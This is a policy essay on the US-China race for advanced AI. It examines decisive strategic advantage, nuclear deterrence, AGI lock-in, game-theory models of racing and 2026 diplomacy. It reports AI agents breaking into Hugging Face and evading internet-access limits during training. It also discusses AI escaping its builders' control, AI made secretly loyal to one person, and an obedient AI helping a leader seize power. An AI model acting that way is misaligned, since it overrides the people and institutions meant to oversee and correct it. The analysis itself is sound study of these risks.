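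Governments can estimate a rival's computing power from its chip purchases and data centres, but they would learn little about its software improvements this way. A data centre could look much the same from outside while its AI researchers became many times more productive. Eth and Davidson therefore argue that governments would need to monitor companies' research progress and test the models they use internally.

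Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. Even the American public has little of this evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research, which is one of the figures needed to tell whether AI's self-improvement has become self-sustaining.

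Chan and colleagues want auditors inside frontier companies, and they want the companies to be required to report how fast they are progressing and how much of their research they have automated. These measures would help the American government measure its own companies' lead. But Washington would still need spies, or reports that Beijing chose to share, to learn what DeepSeek had built, and Beijing would need the same to learn what OpenAI had built.

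## Whether the advantage could be decisive and permanent

A country with a secret lead in AI would still face a rival that can destroy its cities. The last premise of the race argument is that the leader could overpower that rival anyway and then keep it from ever recovering. Both tasks are difficult, for different reasons.

### What "decisive" means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient" to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The advantage needed depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than destruction. Russia, for example, has enough nuclear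 weapons to destroy the United States but could not govern it.

Bostrom's definition concerns what the holder could do, so a government might have a decisive advantage and never use it, out of caution or for moral reasons. An advantage can also last for generations without being decisive, as America's economic lead over Russia has. Even an economic lead that widens on its own, as in Sytsma's model, would be decisive in Bostrom's sense only if the leader could use it to control other countries.

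Lock-in makes a distribution of power permanent, because the losers no longer have any means of reversing it. It does not require a single winner. If AI made both the American and Chinese governments safe from attack and revolution, they might divide the world between them permanently.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if the developer's military capability leapt ahead too fast for rivals to match and its new weapons could overcome nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, rivals could build their own systems or interfere with the leader's. The AI researcher Paul Christiano took a similar view in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book. He thought very fast and surprising progress could be decisive, but otherwise saw little reason to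 think of AI as exceptional.

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* repeats a comparison between a country that alone had superintelligence and the Spanish conquistadors, a small, better-equipped force that defeated the Aztecs. In the discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant noted that a few hundred Spaniards had conquered an empire of millions twice, in Mexico and Peru. Others replied that European diseases and local rebels were a large part of why the Spanish won. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, answered that an AI could recruit human allies too. But unlike the Aztecs, who had no way to attack Spain, China could destroy American cities.

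### What it would take to disarm a nuclear rival

The political scientist James Fearon makes the most detailed case that AI would not end nuclear deterrence. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Until nuclear weapons existed, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear power can destroy them even while its own army is losing. North Korea's population is 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous for either country to invade.

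Fearon compares a war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker country can outbid the stronger one if it cares more about the outcome, as it would if its survival were at stake.

To escape this, the leader would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, intercept them after launch, or combine the two. The table lists the main tasks, with methods that Aschenbrenner and others suggest and countermeasures that Fearon and others expect.

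| Task | How AI might help the attacker | What the rival could do |
|---|---|---|
| Find submarines | Pick out faint traces of them with better sensors and analysis | Use decoys, or keep submarines in large inland lakes |
| Find mobile launchers and bombers | Track them constantly and send tiny drones to sabotage them | Hide them, build decoys and keep some bombers in the air |
| Disable command systems | Hack the networks that carry launch orders | Disconnect the networks, use printed codes and let more officers order a launch |
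| Stop missiles in flight | Design better interceptors and build thousands for each missile | Use missiles that change course, or deliver bombs by torpedo or smuggling |

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find, and countries expect to use them for decades. Pruet and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040, navies would have sensors otherwise expected at the end of the century. The last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have deployed by then.

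AI could also help the leading country by making weapons cheaper. Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The leader could then quickly build what it needed to attack its rival's nuclear forces, and the rival, with weaker AI, would struggle to build countermeasures in time. This argument requires only that AI produce a great deal of hardware, not that it discover a revolutionary new weapon.

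In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner goes further, imagining millions or billions of mouse-sized drones slipping into a country to find and sabotage its nuclear weapons. He also raises the possibility of switching off all the weapons remotely.

### Why a few surviving weapons may be enough

Nuclear weapons may be hard to disable partly because they are old technology. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that the first bombs contained no computers, and that nobody can directly hack a weapon that is not on a network. Hackers could still attack the systems that carry launch orders. Physics limits how much of a submarine's engine noise travels through churning seawater, however capable an AI is. Fearon also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from all the necessary sensors may be too hard for any computer, even a quantum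 one.

The attacker has to destroy every launcher, because the rival needs only a few surviving launchers to retaliate. Suppose the rival has 100 launchers with one missile each, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher before it fires. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of destroying all 100 is only 37 per cent.

If the leader also had a missile shield that stopped nine in ten of the missiles the rival still managed to launch, the chance that none got through would rise to 90 per cent. The leader therefore does not need a perfect first strike or a perfect defence. But if it had overestimated both, and the true rates were 95 per cent for the strike and 70 per cent for the shield, the chance that none got through would be 22 per cent.

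The attacker would have to know these rates before it attacked. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no real-world test. The attacker's odds would be better than calculated here if a breakthrough exposed every submarine at once, and worse if a decoy fooled all the sensors in the same way.

A rival could also deliver bombs without missiles. Russia, apparently worried about American missile defence, has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances. Fearon suggests that a country could hide small nuclear devices in its enemy's territory, bringing them in much as smugglers bring in drugs. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. Hiding bombs would be risky, since they could be found or stolen, but it would make it very hard to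 be sure that a rival was disarmed.

Time may favour the defender. The leader would need factories, tested weapons and trained operators. The rival could use decoys, disperse its launchers and change its launch rules much sooner, although building new submarines would take years. If the leader's AI gave it only an eight-month head start, the rival would probably have time for the simpler measures, provided it noticed the danger.

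Some of those measures would make accidental war more likely. Goldstein and Salib expect a frightened country to consider "dead hand" systems, which would launch missiles automatically unless someone regularly told them not to. Such a country might also let more officers order a launch, in case drones killed its president. A weaker country might threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter. An AI lead could therefore put the leading country in greater danger without disarming its rival.

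### What the leader could win anyway

Nuclear weapons protect a country's most important interests better than its lesser ones. They did not let the United States stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans would not risk their own cities over it. Goldstein and Salib think a country with much better AI could win many conflicts of this kind, and might start more of them. They doubt that, if China were that country, the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. In their view, the loser of the race could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the world.

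Taiwan would be a dangerous intermediate case because both countries care intensely about it. Fearon thinks better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the region at the start of an attack. But he expects AI to favour defenders overall, since attackers have to leave cover and cross open ground.

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, also expects limited gains on the battlefield. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he points out that an opponent in war tries to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. Germany defeated France in 1940 by sending its main force through the Ardennes, but the Allies could have cut that force off if they had realised this sooner. An AI might have identified the best plan, but that plan could still have failed. The AI's army would also need a constant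 supply of drones to replace those the enemy destroyed.

In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) considers AGI an information technology, like the internet. In her view, it could surprise an enemy strategically only after someone had built it into military capabilities. Superhuman hacking might be quicker to use, as Aschenbrenner suggests, but Weisiger doubts that it would leave a well-prepared enemy defenceless.

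Even a complete military victory might not give the winner what it wanted. The United States defeated the governments of Iraq and Afghanistan but could not impose lasting governments of the kind it preferred. These failures are examples of what CNAS means by capability that a state cannot convert into power. Weisiger adds that people might resist an AI-assisted occupier harder if they believed its messages were machine-made propaganda. But Iraq and Afghanistan are an imperfect comparison, because the United States relied on human soldiers and wanted to leave. An occupier with a vast force of obedient robots could stay as long as it liked.

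### What the winner would have to keep doing

If one country overcame these obstacles and disarmed its rivals, it would still have to prevent them from building powerful AI, with or without stolen models, to make its dominance permanent. It would also have to deal with every coalition that formed against it, and its government would have to remain willing to do all this indefinitely.

To make its advantage permanent, the winner could start by controlling compute, for example by demanding inspections of every large data centre and chip factory in the world. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI falls as software improves, so inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites. One stolen model could also undo years of control if the thief had enough chips to run it. Coalitions against the winner might be large, because every country that expected to lose its independence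 would have a reason to join one.

AI could make all this easier. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that an institution run by AGI could keep its goals and power for at least millions of years. They give three reasons:

- Computers can preserve an institution's goals exactly. They can store many copies in different places and automatically correct small errors. A digital mind that understood the founders' wishes could also apply them to new situations, which a written constitution cannot do.
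- AI can do the work that rulers now delegate to people. The institution could test its AI workers in thousands of simulated crises and reset any whose goals had drifted.
- An institution that already dominated the world could watch everyone who might threaten it and stop them from building weapons or a rival power.

Finnveden and colleagues also explain why earlier regimes did not last. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Other regimes lost power in coups or changed course when a leader died. New technologies have also changed what people believe. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and its AI officials would not age and, if truly loyal, would not rebel. But the importance of ageing is uncertain. They cite an analysis suggesting that without ageing the average dictator would rule only four years longer.

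Estimates of computing costs suggest that mass surveillance could become affordable. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, using an AI to watch one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. If computing became 6 to 300 times cheaper in a decade, as past trends suggest, that would fall to between $290 and $15,000 a year.

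However, Finnveden and colleagues start with an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, so they do not show that one country could reach this position. They also assume that people have learned to make AI reliably loyal, which nobody can do yet. They are confident that information could be preserved, but less confident that an AI's goals could be kept from changing as it learns. They claim only that such stability is feasible, not that it is likely. Holden Karnofsky takes the possibility of lock-in seriously, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he lists it among the weakest points of his own argument about AI and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

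The winner could make a temporary advantage permanent in stages, without perfect stability from the start. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant power could first secure its position for a few decades, then use that time to secure the next few hundred years.

Elections would make it harder for a democracy to keep its advantage permanently. A new president could end inspections, share the technology or bring troops home. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could be stable against everything except a vote, but its dominance would then last only as long as voters wanted. A dictator could try to make his policies permanent without anyone else's approval.

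### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. It did not use this monopoly to stop the Soviet programme. An American plan for international control of atomic energy also failed. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, it failed because Stalin realised that America and its allies could outvote him, which would have secured American dominance for a generation.

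It is unclear whether the American nuclear monopoly was ever a decisive advantage. One participant in Grace's discussion thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and building more bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. The Soviets might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Nobody can test either claim, and American leaders in 1945 could not have been sure of the outcome.

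Bostrom thinks caution helps explain why people leave such advantages unused. Few of us would bet everything we own on an even chance of doubling it. Governments are probably similar, but an AI might take the bet if its goals gave enough weight to a huge gain. Restraint in the 1940s is therefore weak evidence about what an AI would do if it made the decision itself.

A government that leads in AI could have fewer reasons for restraint than the United States had when it alone had the atomic bomb. To stop the Soviet bomb by force, the United States would have had to attack a recent ally and probably kill a great many people. A country leading in AI might hope to sabotage a rival's data centres while killing few people. It could also copy a finished model onto all its chips, whereas each atomic bomb needed more uranium or plutonium.

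In other ways, an AI monopoly would be harder to use and to keep than America's nuclear monopoly was. China can retaliate with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union could not do in 1945. China's AI models are also months behind America's, while the Soviet Union was four years behind with the bomb. Soviet spies obtained important information from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to make its own nuclear material. A stolen AI model could run on chips that China already has. Companies also sell AI to the public, which gives rivals a chance to study it.

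Weisiger doubts that even a secure nuclear monopoly would let a country win most of its disputes. Nuclear powers have often struggled against enemies without nuclear weapons, because threats of mass destruction are hard to believe when the stakes are small. A monopoly on AI could be more useful in small disputes, since the country could use AI for limited attacks as well as total war.

### How the winning country could lose

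A country could beat its rivals and then lose control of the AI that made victory possible. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they argue that people who want to race cannot easily dismiss it. A superintelligence that could defeat the armies of other great powers could also, if it escaped control, defeat the army of the country that built it.

The rapid progress that might make superintelligence decisive would also make it harder to control. Safeguards that researchers develop for one generation of AI might fail months later on a far more capable one. In a race, researchers would also have less time and money to develop safeguards, because each country would want to spend more on making its AI powerful.

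This argument is strongest against people who expect a sudden, overwhelming advantage. Someone who wants to stay ahead for economic growth or better computer security can reject the assumption behind it. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and say a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

A few people in the winning country could also use the AI to seize power at home. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controlled a superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. If a president ordered an obedient AI that ran the government's computers to lock Congress out of them, it would comply, whereas human staff might refuse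 or tell a journalist.

The danger could also come from someone with no official power. Fearon cites research by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on AI workers that are secretly loyal to one person. A developer might build this loyalty into an AI before the government put the AI in charge of drones or robots. If several companies supplied the government, one compromised system would be less dangerous, but a single national project would remove that protection.

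Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, as soldiers should when they are given illegal ones. Designing it would require political decisions as well as technical work, and a hurried, secret project would leave little room for public debate. They doubt that any superintelligence could be compatible with democracy.

Some researchers describe war with a rival, loss of control and concentrated power as three barriers that a country would have to overcome to win. If a country had an independent 80 per cent chance of overcoming each one, it would have only about a 50 per cent chance of overcoming all three. Nobody knows the real figures, but a country deciding whether to race should compare the dangers of losing with all three risks, not just with the cost of building the AI.

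### The case for a democratic lead

People who want democracies to lead acknowledge many of these dangers and think the dangers make it more important who leads. Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that he does not know what the right values are, but he trusts free societies because they let people experiment, disagree and correct mistakes. A dictatorship with superintelligence could end that process, perhaps for everyone. As evidence of what the Chinese Communist Party might do with such power, he cites its mass detention of Uyghurs, its crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms and its aim of taking Taiwan.

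He also expects superintelligence to produce new weapons that could eventually spread to terrorists or countries such as North Korea, and he thinks only American leadership can realistically prevent this. Amodei has similarly called for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal.

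Aschenbrenner cites the control of nuclear weapons as a precedent for American-led rules. Countries gave up the bomb in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology, and he argues that American military power ultimately upheld this bargain. The bargain has probably helped keep the number of nuclear powers small, though it did not stop North Korea. But the United States negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 with the Soviet Union, a rival it could not disarm. The treaty is therefore better evidence for agreements between rivals that can hurt each other than for rules enforced by a single dominant power.

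Both sides agree that superintelligence would give whoever controlled it enormous power. Katzke and Futerman fear that this power would destroy a democracy from within. Supporters of a democratic lead can reply that courts, elections and a free press would at least give people a chance to resist, while Xi Jinping already faces few such limits. A long lead would also give a democracy more time to adapt these institutions to AI.

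Other countries would still have to trust the winner after they had lost the power to resist it. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States promise China non-interference, but any later president could withdraw that promise, and China could then do nothing about it.

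## Why both sides race although both fear the result

A government has an obvious reason to race if losing would leave it relying on its rival's promises. But racing makes sense only if it is less dangerous than the alternatives, and many of the people building powerful AI fear they could lose control of it. Two governments can share this fear, agree that both would be safer if both held back, and still race. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain why.

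### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Suppose two countries each choose between restraint and racing without knowing the other's choice. The table shows one country's score for each of the four possible results. The scores are invented, and higher is better. The letter q stands for the chance that a country that wins alone loses control of its AI, which would make its victory worthless.

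| This country's choice | The other restrains itself | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Racing | 5 × (1 − q) | 1 |

If one country races, the other does better by racing too, since it gets 1 instead of 0. If one restrains itself, the other's best choice depends on q. When q is 0.1, winning alone is worth 4.5, compared with 4 from mutual restraint. Each country then does better by racing whatever the other does. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 1 each, although both could have had 4.

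When q is 0.4, winning alone is worth only 3, so a country that trusted its rival to hold back would prefer to hold back too. It would race only because it expected the other to race. This situation is a trust dilemma. Both countries can still end up racing and getting 1 each, but they would hold back if they had a good enough reason to trust each other.

How much trust they need follows from the same table. If p is the probability that the other country restrains itself, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 5(1 − q)p + (1 − p). Restraint is better when

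p > 1 / (5q).

| Chance of losing control (q) | Trust needed (p) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | No amount is enough |
| 0.3 | More than 67% |
| 0.4 | More than 50% |
| 0.5 | More than 40% |
| 0.8 | More than 25% |

Two American officials could therefore agree about China's intentions and still disagree about whether to race, in large part because they disagree about how safe AI is. An official who put q at 10 per cent would race even if China were certain to hold back, while one who put it at 50 per cent would hold back if China were only slightly more likely to race than not.

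One confident government is enough to start a race. Suppose Washington puts q at 0.1 and Beijing puts it at 0.5. Washington will race regardless of what it expects Beijing to do. If Beijing knows this, it will expect no American restraint and race too, even though a fairly modest chance of restraint would have been enough for it to hold back.

### How the stakes change the answer

The example gives no points to a country that holds back while its rival races, which fits the belief that the winner could dominate the loser for ever. But if nuclear weapons and copied technology made second place worth 0.5 points, the trust needed at a q of 0.4 would fall from 50 to 33 per cent. If second place were worth more than 1 point, a country should hold back at the same q even if its rival were certain to race.

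A bigger prize makes restraint harder to justify. If winning alone were worth 10, restraint could not be the better choice until the chance of losing control exceeded 60 per cent. Someone who believes the winner would gain a decisive and permanent advantage therefore needs much stronger evidence of danger before giving up the race than someone who expects a few years of better products.

The table also applies q only to a country that wins alone, but two hurried projects could lose control just as easily as one. If the same risk reduced the value of mutual racing from 1 to 0.6, the trust needed for restraint at a q of 0.4 would drop to 37.5 per cent. A q of 0.2 or less would still rule out restraint.

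### What the formal models assume

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They reason that the three dangers described earlier (war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home) could ruin even the winner. Informed governments should therefore prefer mutual restraint and race only if they believe others will.

Katzke and Futerman's conclusion holds only if those dangers are likely as well as terrible. If together they had an even chance of ruining a victory, a prize of 5 would make the race a trust dilemma, in which each side does better to hold back if it is more than 40 per cent confident that the other will. With a prize of 10, the same dangers would leave the race a prisoner's dilemma. A supporter of racing who expects safeguards to work can therefore accept their reasoning but reject their conclusion.

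*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, presents a more neutral model. Two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. In the model, exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff, A, while the other receives a smaller benefit, B, from adopting the technology later. Restraint here means building AGI more carefully, whereas Katzke and Futerman want countries to agree not to pursue superintelligence.

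Invented figures can illustrate why the difference between A and B matters. Let A be 10 and B be 2, and suppose each country has an even chance of coming first if both go at the same pace. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance to 80 per cent, but adds dangers that lower its expected score by 2 points. If neither accelerates, each can expect 6 points. A country that accelerates alone can expect 6.4 and leaves its rival with 3.6, so both accelerate. Their chances are then even again, and the added danger reduces each country's expected score to 4.

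If technology spread so easily that coming second were worth 6, accelerating alone would bring 7.2 points, compared with 8 if both kept to the baseline, and neither country would have a reason to hurry. Anything that helps a follower catch up, including open models and distillation, could therefore make a race less tempting. American policy tries to prevent such catching up, which may protect the lead but also makes second place worse.

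Abraham and colleagues find that countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks seem greater, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. They think the incentives will favour acceleration until governments have ways of coordinating that rest on common knowledge of the dangers. This is a demanding condition, because Washington and Beijing must both be afraid, and each must know that the other is afraid and that the other is aware of its own fear.

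*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, reaches a gloomier conclusion. It begins with a game in which cooperation would bring the United States and China the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. It then adds "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, repeated rounds of play and the option of striking first, and each addition makes the competition worse.

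The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps people cooperate. A shopkeeper who cheats a customer today loses that customer's business tomorrow. But such a threat is weak in an AI race, because a side that gains a decisive advantage might never need to deal with the loser again. Root finds possible conditions for cooperation only when he also includes dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to others.

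We cannot use these models to determine whether the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma, because they all rest on assumptions about what each outcome is worth. They are more useful for identifying changes that would weaken the reasons to race, such as reducing the gains from winning, making it safer to come second, or convincing both governments of the danger. In a pure prisoner's dilemma, friendly speeches and greater trust would not change either side's choice.

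### The pressure to skimp on safety

Most laboratories choose something between all-out racing and full restraint when they decide how long to test a model, how many researchers to put on safety and which warnings to act on. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this choice in an early model of an AI race, where teams can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. According to a summary by Abraham and colleagues, the risk of disaster in the model depends on how capable the teams are, how hostile they are to one another and how much they know.

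A simple example illustrates the effect of hostility. Suppose two equally good teams each have an even chance of winning if both are careful, and a careful winner causes a disaster 10 per cent of the time. If one team hurries while the other stays careful, its chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, but its chance of causing a disaster if it wins rises to 30 per cent. The overall risk of disaster then rises from 10 to 26 per cent.

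A team that cared only about avoiding disaster would never hurry. But a team that scores its own safe victory as 1, the other team's safe victory as v and a disaster as 0 does better by hurrying whenever v is below about 0.4. So a US government that sees a safe Chinese victory as nearly as bad as a disaster will accept a lot of extra danger to stop China from winning, and a Chinese government that sees a safe American victory the same way will do the same.

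Information about rivals' progress can also add to the danger. A team that learns it is only just behind knows that skipping a few tests might put it ahead. The leader, knowing this, has a reason to skip tests too. Abraham and colleagues object that the 2016 model leaves out why teams invest in AI, so their own model concentrates on the rewards for coming first.

A large lead should ease this pressure, which is why Aschenbrenner wants one. But the leader would need to be sure of its lead and willing to use it up by slowing down. If it tried to protect every month of its lead, a bigger lead would not make it more cautious.

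### Pauses and calls to slow down

AI companies slowed down at least briefly in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company stopped part of its training for two weeks in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, one of OpenAI's agents got around limits on its internet access during training, and the company announced a much wider pause for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

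In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a company would not stop alone while its competitors carried on. These companies did stop alone, because their own systems had misbehaved and carrying on might have harmed them directly. But a two-week pause uses up only about a seventeenth of an eight-month lead. By 1 December the UK AI Security Institute had published tests of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The pauses show that companies will stop to fix a problem they can see, but a long halt to guard against one nobody has seen yet would use up much more of the lead.

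In a September essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and eventually cooperating with other countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. This is how people behave in a trust dilemma, where one side's restraint makes the other's more attractive. However, admitting evaluators does not by itself slow a company down.

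Amodei also wants the United States to stay ahead of China. The two aims are compatible while the lead lasts. If American companies stopped while Chinese ones kept their present pace, an eight-month lead would disappear in about eight months, so any longer slowdown would need China's agreement. Beijing would have to accept second place for the length of any slowdown that preserved the American lead, so mutual restraint might be worth 4 to Washington but much less to Beijing.

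Some people in China already suspect Washington's motives for AI talks. A commentator named Chen, quoted by Asia Times, says the United States is using them to promote global AI rules that would lock other countries into permanent disadvantage, while refusing to compromise on technology and export controls. His opinion is not government policy, but official Chinese statements also ask for more than safety. The government position reported in May by Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) put promoting AI development before improving its governance, and was far from an agreement to slow down.

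Trump has been reluctant to accept anything that might put America second, but at a press conference on 20 November he worried that the technology "may be too super" and announced "joint guardrails" with Xi (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He also told reporters there that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). The first remark suggests some fear of losing control, and the second suggests that he sees a very large prize in winning. In the example above, a large enough prize outweighs a moderate fear.

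### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have nevertheless started to talk. Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments. The White House had not yet formally announced it, though Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, more or less confirmed it in interviews (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, points out that Trump and Xi signed nothing on guardrails.

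American and Chinese officials held AI talks alongside trade negotiations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls these talks the two countries' first AI dialogue and notes that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

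At the September summit, the two governments established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical, but the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and promised another exchange "by November", while China called it AI and promised the exchange "in November". Neither text limits what either country may build. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

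Bessent expected the November talks to cover how to test advanced models before release. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk, but Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes both men).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day a new American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. In the Chinese account, which was more general, Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff, 2026).

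Bessent's wording could be interpreted in different ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any" military decisions, but also that AI should not act autonomously in "major" military actions. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

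Military contacts have also grown. Defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a group that tries to prevent dangerous encounters at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. These meetings were not about AI, but they could help in a crisis that AI caused. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, denied that the United States was trying to strangle China, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in December. By the start of that month, neither government appeared to have announced a formal November session of the AI dialogue.

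China's foreign ministry has said that the United Nations should be the main channel for making AI rules, with talks between China and the United States alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). That would give other countries a say and China more potential allies, but two governments can act faster than nearly 200.

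### Making the incident channel work

An incident channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Suppose an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test that went wrong. Without a quick explanation, Beijing might assume Washington had ordered the break-in. Through the channel, an American official could report the accident, explain how to recognise the agent and say when it had been shut down.

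For that to happen, the official would have to know about the incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make large AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree which incidents to report to each other and assign technical staff to the work. Chan expected them to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

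Even then, Beijing would have to decide whether to believe the explanation, since a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. Computer logs could support an honest explanation, but they might reveal how the AI worked or which weaknesses it had exploited. Triolo thought the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well it protected sensitive information.

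Talks would also have to include the right people. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a gap in both countries between officials who know how to test AI models and those with the authority to make decisions. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend sending senior officials and technical experts together, and blame the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks on the lack of such a balance. They want the dialogue to stay limited to exchanging technical practices, without negotiations over export controls or access to American models. This narrow scope makes agreement easier but does not address the reasons both countries are racing.

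### Checking a promise to hold back

A promise to keep humans in control of weapons would be very hard to check. The same drone can wait for an officer's approval during an inspection and attack without it after a software update. An officer might also approve every recommendation within seconds because there is no time to think. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned in VOA's report that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An inspector would therefore have to examine how soldiers use the system as well as its software, and neither army is likely to allow that.

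Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about checking a promise not to build superintelligence. They argue that such a project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy, and that verification has worked in the past under these conditions. This would be true of a secret laboratory with its own enormous data centre. But AI companies now use the same kinds of chips to serve customers, write software and do AI research, so a company could move towards superintelligence in the same building where it runs a chatbot.

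Inspectors would need to know where the large data centres are, how many advanced chips each one has and what they are used for. They would also need to test the models that companies keep for their own use. The more inspectors saw, the more they could learn about methods worth stealing, so each government would want to inspect its rival thoroughly while admitting as few inspectors as possible.

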